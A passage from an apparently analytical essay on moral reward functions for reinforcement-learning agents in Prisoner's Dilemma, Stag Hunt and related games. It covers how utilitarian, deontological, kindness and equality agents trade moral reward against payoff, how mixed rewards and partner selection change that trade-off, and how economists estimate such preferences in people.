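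As ε falls from 1 to 0, the agent's chance of a penalty in each round averages 1/12 against the selfish opponent and 1/6 against the cooperative one. Over 10,000 rounds, it should receive about 833 penalties against the selfish opponent, for a total moral reward of about −4,200. Against the cooperative opponent, it should receive about 1,667, for a total of about −8,300. The agent accidentally breaks the norm twice as often against the cooperative opponent because that opponent gives it more chances to.

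This result doesn't depend much on the assumption that the agent cooperates from the start. If the agent acted at random against the selfish opponent for the whole run, the opponent would cooperate about 2,500 times and the agent would defect after half of these, for a total of −6,250. That is still better than −8,300. To do worse, the agent would have to defect after two-thirds of the opponent's cooperative moves, which is the behaviour its reward penalises.

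The formula doesn't include the game's payoffs either, so the same reasoning applies to the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Tennant and colleagues (2024) point out that a deontological agent is least likely to violate its norm when it plays with defectors, and they use this to explain why such agents came to prefer defectors as partners.

The conflict may come from a slip in describing negative numbers. A total of −4,200 makes a shorter bar on a chart than −8,300, so someone could call it the smaller reward even though it is the higher one. Or the code may calculate the penalty differently from the published formula. The appendix charts the totals but doesn't give their values in the text, so the conflict remains unresolved. Rerunning the public code and printing the signed totals would settle it.

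If the formula is right, the deontological agent earns more payoff from cooperators and more moral reward from defectors. Even then, the difference in moral reward is weak evidence of what the agent has learned, because in the final round, with no random actions left, it cooperates and gets a moral reward of 0 against both selfish and cooperative opponents.

### Why moral rewards of different types can't be compared

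The last column of the table above shows the moral rewards of five agents that all prefer to cooperate with a cooperative opponent. Their behaviour and payoffs are the same, but their moral rewards range from −8,300 to 55,000. The utilitarian reward counts both players' game points, while the deontological reward counts only violations, so a higher reward doesn't make the utilitarian agent more moral than the others.

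A designer can also change these numbers without changing what an agent prefers to do. If ξ were 1 instead of 5, the kindness agent's total would fall from 37,500 to 7,500, just below the equality agent's total instead of above it. Adding 5 to the deontological agent's reward in every round would raise its total from −8,300 to 41,700, which is more than the kindness agent gets. The agent would receive the extra 5 whatever it did, so it would have no reason to act differently.

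In the 2024 study, Tennant and colleagues rescaled the moral rewards "for comparability", using the lowest and highest totals observed for each type. This puts every type on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it easier to see where each one did well relative to its own past results. A score of 0.8 can still mean different things for two types, because the ends of each scale depend on which opponents the agents met and how those opponents behaved.

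Rescaling can also magnify chance differences. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the kindness agent's average total over 100 runs should be about 37,500 against every opponent. Randomness in its actions would typically move that average by about 20 points. After rescaling, its lowest average would become 0 and its highest would become 1, as if it had failed completely against one opponent and succeeded completely against another.

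The same care is needed with the 2024 finding that the deontological agent earned the lowest payoff of any type but often had a high moral reward. This reward is never above 0, so "high" can only mean high for a deontological agent. The finding therefore doesn't show that these agents gained more moral reward for the payoff they gave up than the utilitarian agents did.

A researcher can still measure how well each agent met its own standard by comparing its moral reward with the best and worst it could have got against the same moves by the opponent. In the final round against a selfish opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian agent gets a moral reward of 5 from a possible range of 4 to 5, and the kindness agent gets 5 from a range of 0 to 5. Both got the highest moral reward they could, and both earned 1 point less in material payoff than a selfish agent would have. The comparison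 is uninformative for the deontological agent in that round, because both of its actions score 0 after the opponent has defected.

To compare agent types, a researcher has to judge them all by one standard, as Tennant and colleagues did with their social outcome measures. The deontological, kindness and mixed-virtue agents produced joint payoffs as high as the utilitarian agent's, although none of them was trained to maximise the joint payoff. The equality agent was rewarded only for equality, but in all three games it produced less equality than the other moral agents, including one rewarded only for cooperating. This was because it had not finished learning in some of the runs.

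## Mixing self-interest into the moral reward

The utilitarian, kindness and mixed-virtue agents all cooperate with a selfish opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each earns 1 point a round less than a selfish agent would. A designer could try to remove this loss by adding the agent's own payoff or a more defensive virtue to the reward. This works only if the combined reward leads the agent to treat cooperators and defectors differently, which several natural mixtures fail to do.

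### Kindness mixed with equality

With equal weights, an agent that combines equality with kindness didn't defend itself better than the kindness agent. Tennant and colleagues report that in all three games the combined agent avoided exploitation only when the weight on equality, β, was above 0.8. The weights they list are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the only one above 0.8 is 1, which is the pure equality agent. Tennant and colleagues therefore didn't find a real mixture that protects itself.

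The reward formula implies that one exists. Let e be the equality reward for cooperating with a defector. The mixed-virtue agent gets βe + (1 − β) for cooperating and β for defecting, because mutual defection is perfectly equal. Defecting is better when

β > 1 / (2 − e)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, e is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.625. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, e is 4/7 and the threshold is 0.70. So only one of the six weights, 0.8, gave a result that conflicts with the formula.

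Slow learning could explain it. If the opponent cooperates with probability p in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with β = 0.8 earns 0.96p − 0.28 more by cooperating than by defecting. At the start, all the opponent's moves are random, so even a selfish opponent that already prefers to defect cooperates about half the time, and the agent earns 0.2 more by cooperating. Cooperation continues to earn more for roughly the first 4,200 of the 10,000 rounds. By the end, defection earns 0.28 more, but the agent has almost stopped exploring. Tennant and colleagues started every Q-value at 0, which helps an early preference persist. Runs of 50,000 rounds at β = 0.8 would show whether this explanation is right.

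If it is, a mixture just above the threshold would behave better than either virtue alone. At β = 0.7, a fully trained agent would defect against a permanent defector but cooperate with anyone who cooperates more than about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the equality agent. The mixture would also gain by ending a run of mutual defection with tit-for-tat. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating once to restore cooperation is worth 9.58 in moral reward, while continuing to defect is worth 7. The equality agent prefers to keep defecting.

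In return, the agent gives up kindness towards defectors. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, this trade leaves it worse off even materially, because it gets 1 point instead of 2 when it refuses to volunteer for a shirker.

### Own payoff plus joint payoff

Another option is to mix self-interest with the utilitarian reward. If the joint payoff has weight w and the agent's own payoff has weight 1 − w, the reward simplifies to

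m + w × o

where m is the agent's payoff and o the opponent's. Economists call this altruism, and w is the degree of altruism.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 2, so it changes the reward by 2w − 1. This change is the same whatever the opponent does. In a single round, the agent therefore cooperates with everyone if w is above 1/2, defects against everyone if w is below 1/2, and is indifferent at exactly 1/2. This means that no weight gives partial protection against exploitation. A utilitarian agent with 40 per cent self-interest is exactly as exploitable as one with none, and at 60 per cent it plays like a selfish agent.

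In Prisoner's Dilemmas that aren't additive, the result can be worse. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating against a defector earns a reward of 5w and defecting earns 1 + w, so the agent cooperates when w is above 1/4. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 + 3w and defecting earns 5, so the agent cooperates only when w is at least 2/3. An agent with w = 0.5 therefore defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, which is the opposite of what a designer would want.

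Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, analyse the same game with all payoffs doubled. They ask when two equally altruistic players can sustain cooperation with a "grim trigger", a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. For w between 1/4 and 2/3, the players can't sustain cooperation this way at any discount factor, because they are selfish enough to be tempted to defect but too altruistic to carry out the punishment.

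This gap disappears with the payoffs of Tennant and colleagues, and a little altruism makes cooperation easier to sustain. By Alger and Weibull's formula, two selfish players need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain it with a grim trigger, while two players with w = 0.25 need only about 0.29.

The weight could also vary with the partner. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives each learning agent a string of artificial genes and adds other agents' rewards to its own in proportion to how similar their genes are. When two agents share three of their four genes, this turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game in which cooperating is always better. Such an agent can cooperate with relatives and defect against strangers, but a close relative that defects could still exploit it, because the weight depends on the partner's genes and not on its behavior.

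### Own payoff plus a penalty

The deontological agent has no reason to prefer either action against a defector, because both score 0. Adding its own payoff to its reward breaks the tie:

m − ξ if the agent defects and the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise m

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises m by 1 whatever the opponent does, but it incurs the penalty ξ if the opponent cooperated last round. If ξ is greater than 1, an agent that considers one round at a time plays tit-for-tat, cooperating if the opponent cooperated last round and defecting if the opponent defected. If ξ is exactly 1, the agent still defects after a defection but is indifferent after cooperation.

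Against a permanent defector, this agent earns 2 points a round, the same as a selfish agent. It also loses nothing by the original deontological standard, because it never breaks the norm. Against a permanent cooperator it earns 3, where a selfish agent earns 4. Unlike the norm alone, its payoff also gives it a reason to restore cooperation. If it and a tit-for-tat player have been defecting against each other, switching to cooperation is worth 1 + 27 = 28 at a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 20 for continuing to defect.

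These are calculations, not experimental results, and a Q-learner might not find the best behaviour. The selfish agent in the 2023 study never learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat, so it would probably defect against this agent too. Both would then get 2, and the moral agent would neither lose nor gain anything. Tennant and colleagues suggested mixing selfish and moral rewards as future work, and researchers have since trained language models on such mixtures.

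However, an agent with the mixed reward weighs the penalty for breaking the norm against the points it would gain. With a penalty of 1.5, the agent keeps the norm in the Prisoner's Dilemma of Tennant and colleagues but breaks it in the textbook version, where exploiting a cooperator gains 2 points. A penalty of 5 is enough for both games, but not for a game in which betrayal gains 6. To set a large enough penalty, the designer has to know the most the agent will be able to gain by betrayal.

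### What if everyone did the same?

A *Homo moralis* player, or moralist, combines self-interest with concern for what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy. With two players, where x is the player's own strategy, y is the opponent's and π is the material payoff, its utility is

U = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The weight κ (kappa) is the degree of morality. At 0 the player is selfish, and at 1 it considers only what would happen if both players acted alike. Economists have estimated κ in people, and *Evolutionarily stable preferences* reports conditions under which evolution favours players of this type.

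Against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a moralist gets 3 by cooperating and 4(1 − κ) + 2κ = 4 − 2κ by defecting. Against a defector, it gets (1 − κ) + 3κ = 1 + 2κ by cooperating and 2 by defecting. In both cases cooperation is best when κ is at least 1/2. Like the altruist, the moralist is therefore either selfish or fully exploitable.

The two thresholds are equal here only because of the payoffs. An altruist deciding whether to betray a cooperator considers the opponent's loss, which is 3 − 1 = 2. A moralist considers how much less it would earn from defecting if the opponent also defected, which is 4 − 2 = 2. Alger and Weibull call altruism purely consequentialist and this kind of morality partly deontological, because the moralist cares about what would be right for both players to do even when it knows the other won't do it.

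In the Stag Hunt, when the partner goes after the hare, an altruist hunts the stag only if w is at least 1/2, because its help gives the partner 2 points and it loses 1. A moralist does so if κ is at least 1/4, because it also considers the 5 points it would get if both hunted the stag.

Alger and Weibull show an even sharper difference in a coordination game, where a group chooses between two conventions and a player earns points only from others who choose the same one. Each match is worth a under convention A and a smaller amount, b, under B. If everyone follows B, an altruist stays with B however much it cares about the others, because switching alone would help nobody. A moralist switches if κ is above b/a. At first everyone loses points, because the lone moralist earns nothing and each of the others loses a match. But if enough players are moral, the early switchers make A attractive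 to less moral players, and eventually even selfish ones follow. When a is four times b, a group in which 20 per cent are moral enough to switch alone will eventually move to A even if the rest are selfish.

Partial morality can also backfire. In the game with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, a moralist with κ = 0.4 gets 6.8 by betraying a cooperator and 6 by cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 2.4 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Like the half-altruist, it therefore does better by betraying cooperators and cooperating with defectors. Alger and Weibull write that in games like this one, moralists with any κ can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough, but their formulas rule out the grim trigger for κ between 1/3 and 1/2.

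In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) built a learning agent that corresponds to κ = 1. It stores a value for "everyone cooperates" and one for "everyone defects", and updates them only after rounds in which all players took the same action. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to cooperate with each other, while ordinary Q-learners defected. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is vulnerable to defection. This is because a trained agent doesn't update its values when it cooperates and its opponent defects, so it can't learn from being exploited.

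### A learner that changes its priorities

All the mixtures so far have fixed weights. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, studied a learner whose priorities depend on how unequal the payoffs currently are. It has two goals, a higher joint payoff and a smaller gap between the players. At each step it pursues the joint payoff with probability

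ω = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

and otherwise tries to reduce the gap. Here d is the current difference in average payoff per round, and σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. At σ = 0.1, the value for the main experiment, the learner considers only the joint payoff when the players are equal. When they are 0.3 points apart, it tries to reduce the gap about 99 per cent of the time.

Each of these learners has a strategy that gives its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. It compares this strategy with a slightly altered one, rather than using Q-learning, and switches if the altered one would better serve its current goal against the opponent's present strategy. A selfish learner does the same, but its only goal is its own payoff.

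The main game is the Prisoner's Dilemma of Tennant and colleagues with 2 points subtracted from every payoff, so the results are directly comparable. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6 per cent of runs, and nearly all the others ended in mutual defection. When a fairness-minded learner replaced one of them, more than 99 per cent of runs ended in cooperation. On Tennant and colleagues' scale, a selfish learner earns about 2.1 points a round against a selfish opponent, and a fairness-minded learner earns about 3, which is about 0.9 more.

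McAvoy and colleagues trace how this happens when both players start by always defecting. The payoffs are equal but low, so the fairness-minded learner begins to cooperate occasionally, which lowers its payoff. Once it falls behind, it changes its strategy to reduce the gap, which makes its cooperation depend more on the opponent's. Eventually the selfish learner earns more by cooperating than by defecting, so it adapts.

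Neither the joint payoff nor fairness is enough as the only goal. A learner that pursued only the joint payoff usually cooperated unconditionally and was exploited, like the utilitarian agent. One that pursued only fairness got equal but often low payoffs, like the equality agent. The variant most relevant here combined fairness with the learner's own payoff, and it did about as badly as a selfish learner. Replacing concern for the joint payoff with self-interest removed the learner's reason to take the first step out of mutual defection, because that step lowers its own payoff.

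Selfish learning earned more against either type of opponent with fewer than about 20 learning steps, while the fairness-minded rule earned more after about 60. The selfish opponent never earned less than the fairness-minded learner in any of the games, so the fairness-minded learner gains compared with a selfish learner in its place but doesn't earn more than its opponent. McAvoy and colleagues chose σ for each game by testing which value earned the fairness-minded learner the most, although they report similar results with a single value of 0.25.

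In the Stag Hunt with the same payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used, the share of runs with an efficient outcome rose from 63 to 90 per cent. The improvement is smaller than in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because two selfish learners already do fairly well. In a second Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the share rose from 38 to 60 per cent. In that game, if both players are defecting and one switches to cooperation, the joint payoff falls from 4 to 3, so even the fairness-minded learner can't get the pair out of mutual defection.

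Caring about fairness costs a player money when the opponent's strategy enforces an unequal split. McAvoy and colleagues simulated a selfish learner and a fairness-minded learner against a fixed "extortionate" strategy, which cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile but always keeps the larger share of the gains. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and €0. By calculation from the published strategy, a player who always cooperates with it earns about €0.19 a round and gives the extortioner about €0.37, while always defecting earns both players €0.10. The selfish learner came to cooperate, but the fairness-minded learner did not cooperate fully, giving up money to avoid a larger gap in payoffs.

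Mixing in a fairness reward can also make an agent easier to exploit. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, trained Q-learners on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Each agent kept separate estimates for its own payoff and for a fairness reward, and chose actions by their weighted sum. With a low weight on fairness, responders mostly demanded half. With a moderate weight, proposers always offered half, and responders more often became willing to accept 30 per cent. With a high weight, responders again demanded half. A responder willing to accept 30 per cent lost little while its partner was fair, but a selfish proposer who met it later could keep 70 per cent.

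### Which mixtures reduce the cost

The table shows how much material payoff each type of agent loses in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its reward is a fixed-weight mixture of self-interest and moral reward. It assumes that each agent has fully learned the best action for a single round.

| Mixture | Cost against Always Defect | Cost against Always Cooperate | Moral conduct given up |
|---|---|---|---|
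| Equality and kindness, β below 0.625 | 1 | 1 | Equality with defectors |
| Equality and kindness, β above 0.625 | 0 | 1 | Kindness to defectors |
| Own and joint payoff, or *Homo moralis*, weight below 1/2 | 0 | 0 | All cooperation |
| Own and joint payoff, or *Homo moralis*, weight above 1/2 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Own payoff and a penalty above 1 | 0 | 1 | Refusal to break the norm at any price |

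Agents with either of two mixed rewards avoid losing to defectors and still cooperate with cooperators. The payoff-plus-penalty reward is the safer of the two because its moral standard never required kindness to defectors, and because its payoff term leads agents to volunteer in the Volunteer's Dilemma when the opponent shirks.

Every mixture in the table that still cooperates at all earns less than a selfish agent against Always Cooperate. The selfish agent earns its extra point by exploiting its partner, so any agent that refuses to do so must earn less. The fairness-minded learner earned more than a selfish one by changing what its opponent did, which is impossible against an opponent whose behaviour is fixed.

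## When agents choose or attract their partners

In the two-player experiment, an agent plays the same opponent for the whole run. A kindness agent paired with a selfish one ends up earning 1 point a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma and can't leave for a better partner. If it met many different agents and half of them cooperated, it would average 2 points, the same as each selfish agent earns when two of them play each other. Fixed pairs can also understate a moral agent's risk of being exploited. Two kindness agents earn 3 points each when they only play each other, but in a mixed population they would also meet exploiters, who might seek them out.

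### When like meets like

Assortment is the tendency of agents to meet their own type more often than chance would produce. Suppose a few moral agents that always cooperate live among many selfish agents that always defect. A moral agent meets another moral agent with probability σ and a selfish one otherwise. (This σ is unrelated to the tolerance for inequality in the previous section.) With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used so far, its average payoff is

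3σ + 1 × (1 − σ) = 1 + 2σ

The selfish agents rarely meet a moral one, so they earn about 2. The moral agents earn less than the selfish majority when σ is below 1/2, the same when it equals 1/2, and more when it is above 1/2.

This is the earlier formula for cost per type, 1 − 2 × (rise in the opponent's cooperation rate), but the rise has a different cause. In the two-player experiment, the equality agent cooperated more because of what its partner did. Here nobody changes their behaviour, but moral agents meet cooperators more often than selfish agents do. In the 2024 study by Tennant and colleagues, cooperating still lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 but gives the partner 3. A rare cooperator earns 3σ and the selfish majority earns 1, so the break-even value of σ falls to 1/3.

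Assortment can arise without anyone recognising a moral partner, and Alger and Weibull (2013) give several examples in *Homo Moralis*. If siblings each take their values from one parent at random, σ is 1/2 between them, which is the break-even point in the first game. In another example, business students graduate in classes of 100. A teacher in one class changes the values of 40 students on average, and graduates choose a classmate as a business partner half the time. A student with the new values then has a probability of about 1/2 × 39/99, or 0.2, of having a partner who shares them. At that level of assortment, a moral cooperator would earn 1.4 in the first game, well short of 2.

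### How much morality evolution favours

Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would last if people with higher material payoffs became more common over time. They found that the lasting preferences are those of a *Homo moralis* player whose degree of morality, κ, equals σ.

To see why, consider a rare newcomer who plays strategy y among residents who play x. The newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so its average material payoff is

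(1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y)

This is the utility of a *Homo moralis* player with κ = σ. Residents with that degree of morality therefore already play the strategy that would earn a newcomer the most, so a newcomer who behaves differently earns less than they do.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the first set of payoffs, a moralist cooperates when κ is above 1/2. Cooperation also starts to earn more than defection when assortment passes 1/2. Moral behaviour doesn't always survive, even when the stable type has a positive κ. In the business example, that type has a κ of 0.2, so it defects in this game just as a selfish player would. Selfish players would earn the same, so evolution couldn't remove them from that population.

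The result depends on some strong assumptions. Each player's type is private, so a moral player can't cooperate only with other moral players. Pairs form by chance, with probabilities the players can't influence, and Alger and Weibull leave out partner choice. Players also have correct beliefs about the mix of types and respond to it as well as they can by their own standards. The prediction changes if players can see which group a partner belongs to. In Alger and Weibull's simplest model, where new values appear in one group at a time, people are moral towards members of their own group and entirely selfish towards everyone else.

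Alger and Weibull (2016) extended the result to groups of any finite size, but Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, found that it fails when assortment can evolve. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the central theorem and a way to repair it, but also reports that the repaired result fails if players can settle on mixed strategies, which randomise between actions. In that case, any stable preference would produce the behaviour of an altruist.

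### Sixteen agents that choose their partners

Partner choice could create assortment if cooperators picked each other. Tennant and colleagues cite work by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi in which partner choice led even a population of selfish learners to cooperate. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves, for two selection rules, that choosing partners promotes cooperation among learners, but only if the population varies enough. If everyone cooperated equally often, it wouldn't matter whom an agent chose.

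In the 2024 study by Tennant and colleagues, sixteen agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In every episode, each agent chooses a partner and plays one round with it, so an agent plays two games per episode on average, and popular agents play more. Each run lasts 30,000 episodes, and the results are averaged over 20 runs.

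Each agent has two small neural networks instead of a table of eight numbers. The first chooses a partner after seeing the last move of each of the other 15 agents. The second chooses whether to cooperate after seeing only that partner's last move. Both networks learn from the same reward. Agents never stop exploring, and they pick a random partner 10 per cent of the time and a random move 5 per cent of the time.

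No agent can see another's type. But every agent keeps the same place in the list of last moves, so the first network could learn to favour particular individuals. The second can't tell individuals apart, so it has to treat a lifelong cooperator the same way as a defector who has just cooperated by accident.

The agents are of nine types. Besides the selfish agent and four of the moral agents from the two-player experiment (all but the mixed-virtue agent), there are four anti-social ones. With m and o as the agent's and the partner's payoffs and ξ = 5, their rewards are:

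- Anti-utilitarian: −(m + o)
- Malicious deontological: ξ if the agent defects and the partner's last move was to cooperate, otherwise 0
- Inequality: |m − o| / (m + o)
- Aggression: ξ if the agent defects, otherwise 0

Tennant and colleagues built nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type.

The reward formulas imply which partners each type should prefer. The table shows the highest reward an agent can get in one game with a partner that always cooperates and with one that always defects.

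| Agent | Reward with a cooperator | Reward with a defector | Better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 1 | Cooperator |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | Cooperator |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | Either, if it never makes a mistake |
| Equality | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Anti-utilitarian | −4 | −2 | Defector |
| Malicious deontological | 5 | 0 | Cooperator |
| Inequality | 1 | 1 | Either |
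| Aggression | 5 | 5 | Either |

Of the four pro-social types, only the utilitarian agent has a reason to seek out cooperators. The selfish and malicious deontological agents also prefer cooperators, but to exploit them. Partner choice in this population therefore does little to bring cooperators together.

The choices that Tennant and colleagues observed mostly fit this pattern. The malicious deontological agent avoided selfish partners and looked for cooperators. In the population with a selfish majority, most types chose selfish partners about as often as they chose others, so defecting didn't make an agent less likely to be chosen. The selfish agents often chose the inequality agent, which has a reason to cooperate with defectors because its reward is the same whether it exploits its partner or is exploited.

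### How the majority affected cooperation

Cooperation was highest in the populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority, at about 70 per cent by the end. Much of this cooperation came from the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents, which made up ten of the 16 agents in each population and all learned to cooperate almost fully. If the other six had defected except when they moved at random, the rate would still have been about 62 per cent. The population with a deontological majority also had ten such agents but reached only about 60 per cent, because its deontological agents kept choosing partners that defected.

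The selfish agent mostly defected, whichever type of agent was in the majority. With a utilitarian majority, it cooperated more at first, but the rate fell to 10 per cent in the second half of training. But with an equality majority, it came to cooperate about 40 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the equality agents did.

This 40 per cent is an average over 20 runs. Apart from exploration, an agent's choice at any moment depends only on its partner's last move, so it can always cooperate, always defect, copy that move or do the opposite. The average could come from selfish agents that copied their partners, or from some that always cooperated and others that always defected.

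Tennant and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes cooperate to attract partners, but their published algorithm makes this hard to learn. After a game, the agent updates its estimate using the reward it received and the estimated value of the next state. That next state is the partner's move in the same game, which the agent's own move can't affect because both players move at the same time. If an agent's good record later attracts a better partner, the move that built the record gets no direct credit.

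An indirect effect may explain why the equality majority influenced the selfish agent more. An equality agent does best by matching its partner, and it sees the partner's last move, so it has a reason to cooperate with agents that have recently cooperated. A selfish agent that happens to be cooperating would then meet more cooperation, and could come to associate the two. It would not learn this association from utilitarian agents, because they cooperate whatever their partner did last. Nobody has tested this explanation.

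The kindness agents defected more and more for a long period before they learned to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to defectors being chosen more often, but the same gap in the algorithm casts doubt on that explanation. A kindness agent gets 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting in every game, and the update doesn't credit it for extra games, so the cause of the rise in defection remains unclear.

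The population with an equality majority was less successful at producing equality. Its average equality reward never rose above 0.7. Since exploitation scores 0 in this version of the game, at least three in ten games still ended in exploitation. The equal games were split evenly between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The lower of the two payoffs in each game averaged about 1.5 with utilitarian and kindness majorities, more than with any other majority.

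### Who earned the least

Pro-social agents generally earned less material payoff than selfish and anti-social ones, and the deontological agent earned the least. Comparing types within one population roughly measures how much payoff each type loses, since a lone selfish agent and a lone deontological agent have the same 14 other potential partners. However, each chooses its own partners and attracts different ones, so the two don't play the same games.

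Partner choice also changes what the moral scores mean, because the kindness agent's total now depends on how many games it plays. Tennant and colleagues found that pro-social types other than the deontological one got their highest moral rewards in populations with an anti-social majority. For the kindness agent, this is probably because exploiters chose it often. Each such game adds 5 to its moral reward and nothing to its payoff, so a high moral score can mean that it was exploited often.

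After the rescaling described earlier, the deontological agent often had a high moral reward for its type, especially when deontological agents were in the majority.

### Why the deontological agents chose defectors

In the population where deontological agents were the majority, they mostly chose the anti-utilitarian and aggression agents, which defected against them. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the deontological agents' penalty, which they can't incur with a partner that has just defected.

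Once the agent has learned to cooperate, little moral reward is at stake. It defects only through random moves, in about 2.5 per cent of its games. The resulting penalty averages about 0.12 a game with a reliable cooperator and almost zero with a reliable defector. By choosing the defector, the agent avoids a moral penalty of 0.12 but gives up 3 points of material payoff. The preference may have formed early in training, when the agent still defected often and the penalties would have been much larger. If the agent never defected by accident, it would have no continuing reason to avoid cooperators.

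Morality accounts for only the part of this loss that the norm requires, which is 1 point out of 4. A selfish agent earns 4 by choosing a cooperator and exploiting it. The norm forbids this, but an agent that chose a cooperator and cooperated would still earn 3. The deontological agent instead chooses a defector and cooperates, which earns it 0. Even with a defector, it could earn 1 by defecting back, which the norm allows.

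Someone could reply that a strict concern for one's own record does lead to this avoidance, since a person can avoid ever breaking a promise by never making one. On that view, the whole loss is due to the moral standard, because the agent chose the option ranked highest under its standard.

The norm's effect on the other agents is a stronger reason to call it badly specified. The penalty is meant to protect cooperators, but the agents subject to it learned to avoid cooperators and play with exploiters. The anti-utilitarian and aggression agents earned especially high payoffs in this population. Tennant and colleagues describe the behaviour as self-sabotage and attribute it to a narrowly defined norm.

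### Extending the norm to partner choice

One remedy is to penalise the agent for choosing a partner whose last move was to defect. A penalty just above 0.12 would be enough to reverse the preference of an agent that has learned to cooperate. The penalty would have to be larger early in training, because an agent that moves at random loses about 2.5 per game with a reliable cooperator.

Another remedy is to reward the agent for keeping the norm instead of punishing it for breaking it. Suppose it gets 5 for cooperating with a partner that has just cooperated, and 0 otherwise. Its preferred move with any given partner would stay the same, so a fully trained agent in a fixed pair would behave much as it does under the punishment. But when agents choose their partners, the rewarded agent would look for cooperators, because it would get about 5 a game with them and almost nothing with defectors.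 Switching from punishment to reward could then be worth 3 points a game.

That figure applies to this Prisoner's Dilemma, the only game in the 2024 study. In the Volunteer's Dilemma from the two-player experiment, an agent that always cooperates earns 4 with a cooperator and 2 with a defector, so choosing a defector over a cooperator would lower its payoff by 2 points.

Neither remedy would stop exploiters from choosing the deontological agent. Tennant and colleagues describe no way for an agent to refuse a game. An agent that cooperates both with a cooperator it chose and with a defector that chose it earns 3 in the first game and 0 in the second, for an average of 1.5.

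In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues let agents both choose and refuse partners. Most populations evolved almost full cooperation. But when agents tolerated few defections, or when refusing and being alone reduced their payoffs only slightly, some populations ended with every agent isolated. A moral agent that can refuse games avoids exploitation, but it can also miss the gains from cooperating.

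A norm could also require agents to punish defectors. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared populations of learning agents with and without partner selection. When agents could punish defectors and choose partners, they came to prefer cooperators and agents who punished justly, and they ended up cooperating more than when they could only punish. With direct punishment alone, cooperation seems to have risen for a while before free-riding increased again.

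### When agents can't see who is moral

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, found a possible exception to the natural expectation that moral agents would do better if they could recognise each other. They simulated a society of hunter-gatherers in which a language model played each character. The characters could hunt together, share food, rob each other and have children who inherited their moral type. Each run started with eight characters, two of each type: selfish, loyal to kin, cooperative with those who reciprocate, and cooperative with everyone.

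Universal cooperators survived to the end in 4 of 8 runs when the characters could see each other's types, and in all 4 runs when types were hidden. Reciprocators survived in 2 of 8 runs with visible types and 2 of 4 with hidden ones. Zhou and colleagues argue that reciprocators sometimes mistook cooperators for selfish characters and turned them away, while universal cooperators didn't need to judge anyone and quickly earned a good reputation.

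The evidence for an advantage from hiding types is weak. If universal cooperators still had a 50% chance of surviving each run, they would survive all four one time in sixteen. A type can also survive to the end of a run with only one poor member, so survival is an unreliable measure of material payoff.

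## Measuring the trade-off in people

The designer of a simulation defines the moral reward and can print its total after every run, but a researcher studying people has to infer it from their choices, usually by offering them money and seeing how much they give up.

One game is rarely enough to identify a player's motive, because several motives can lead to the same sacrifice. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. Suppose the dictator has €9, and each euro she gives becomes €2 for the recipient. If she gives money away, she may value the recipient's income, dislike being ahead, or think that anyone in her position should give.

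The amount given can help identify a dislike of inequality, since a dictator with only that motive would give €3, leaving both players with €6. But van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) show in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* that the game can't separate altruism from the *Homo moralis* concern for what would happen if everyone acted alike. Suppose each player is equally likely to be the dictator. An altruist gives everything away if she values a euro for the recipient at more than half a euro of her own. A moralist gives everything away if κ, the weight on that concern, is above one half. Below those thresholds both give nothing, so their choices look the same.

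### Separating outcomes from principles

In a later version of the same paper, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) report an experiment designed to tell these motives apart. At Tilburg University, 136 subjects played 18 games, six of each of three kinds:

- Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma: the second mover sees what the first mover did before choosing.
- Trust game: the first mover either ends the game with equal payoffs or invests. After an investment, the second mover either shares the proceeds equally or keeps most of them.
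- Ultimatum game: the first mover proposes an equal or an unequal split. The second mover can reject an unequal one, which leaves both players with very little.

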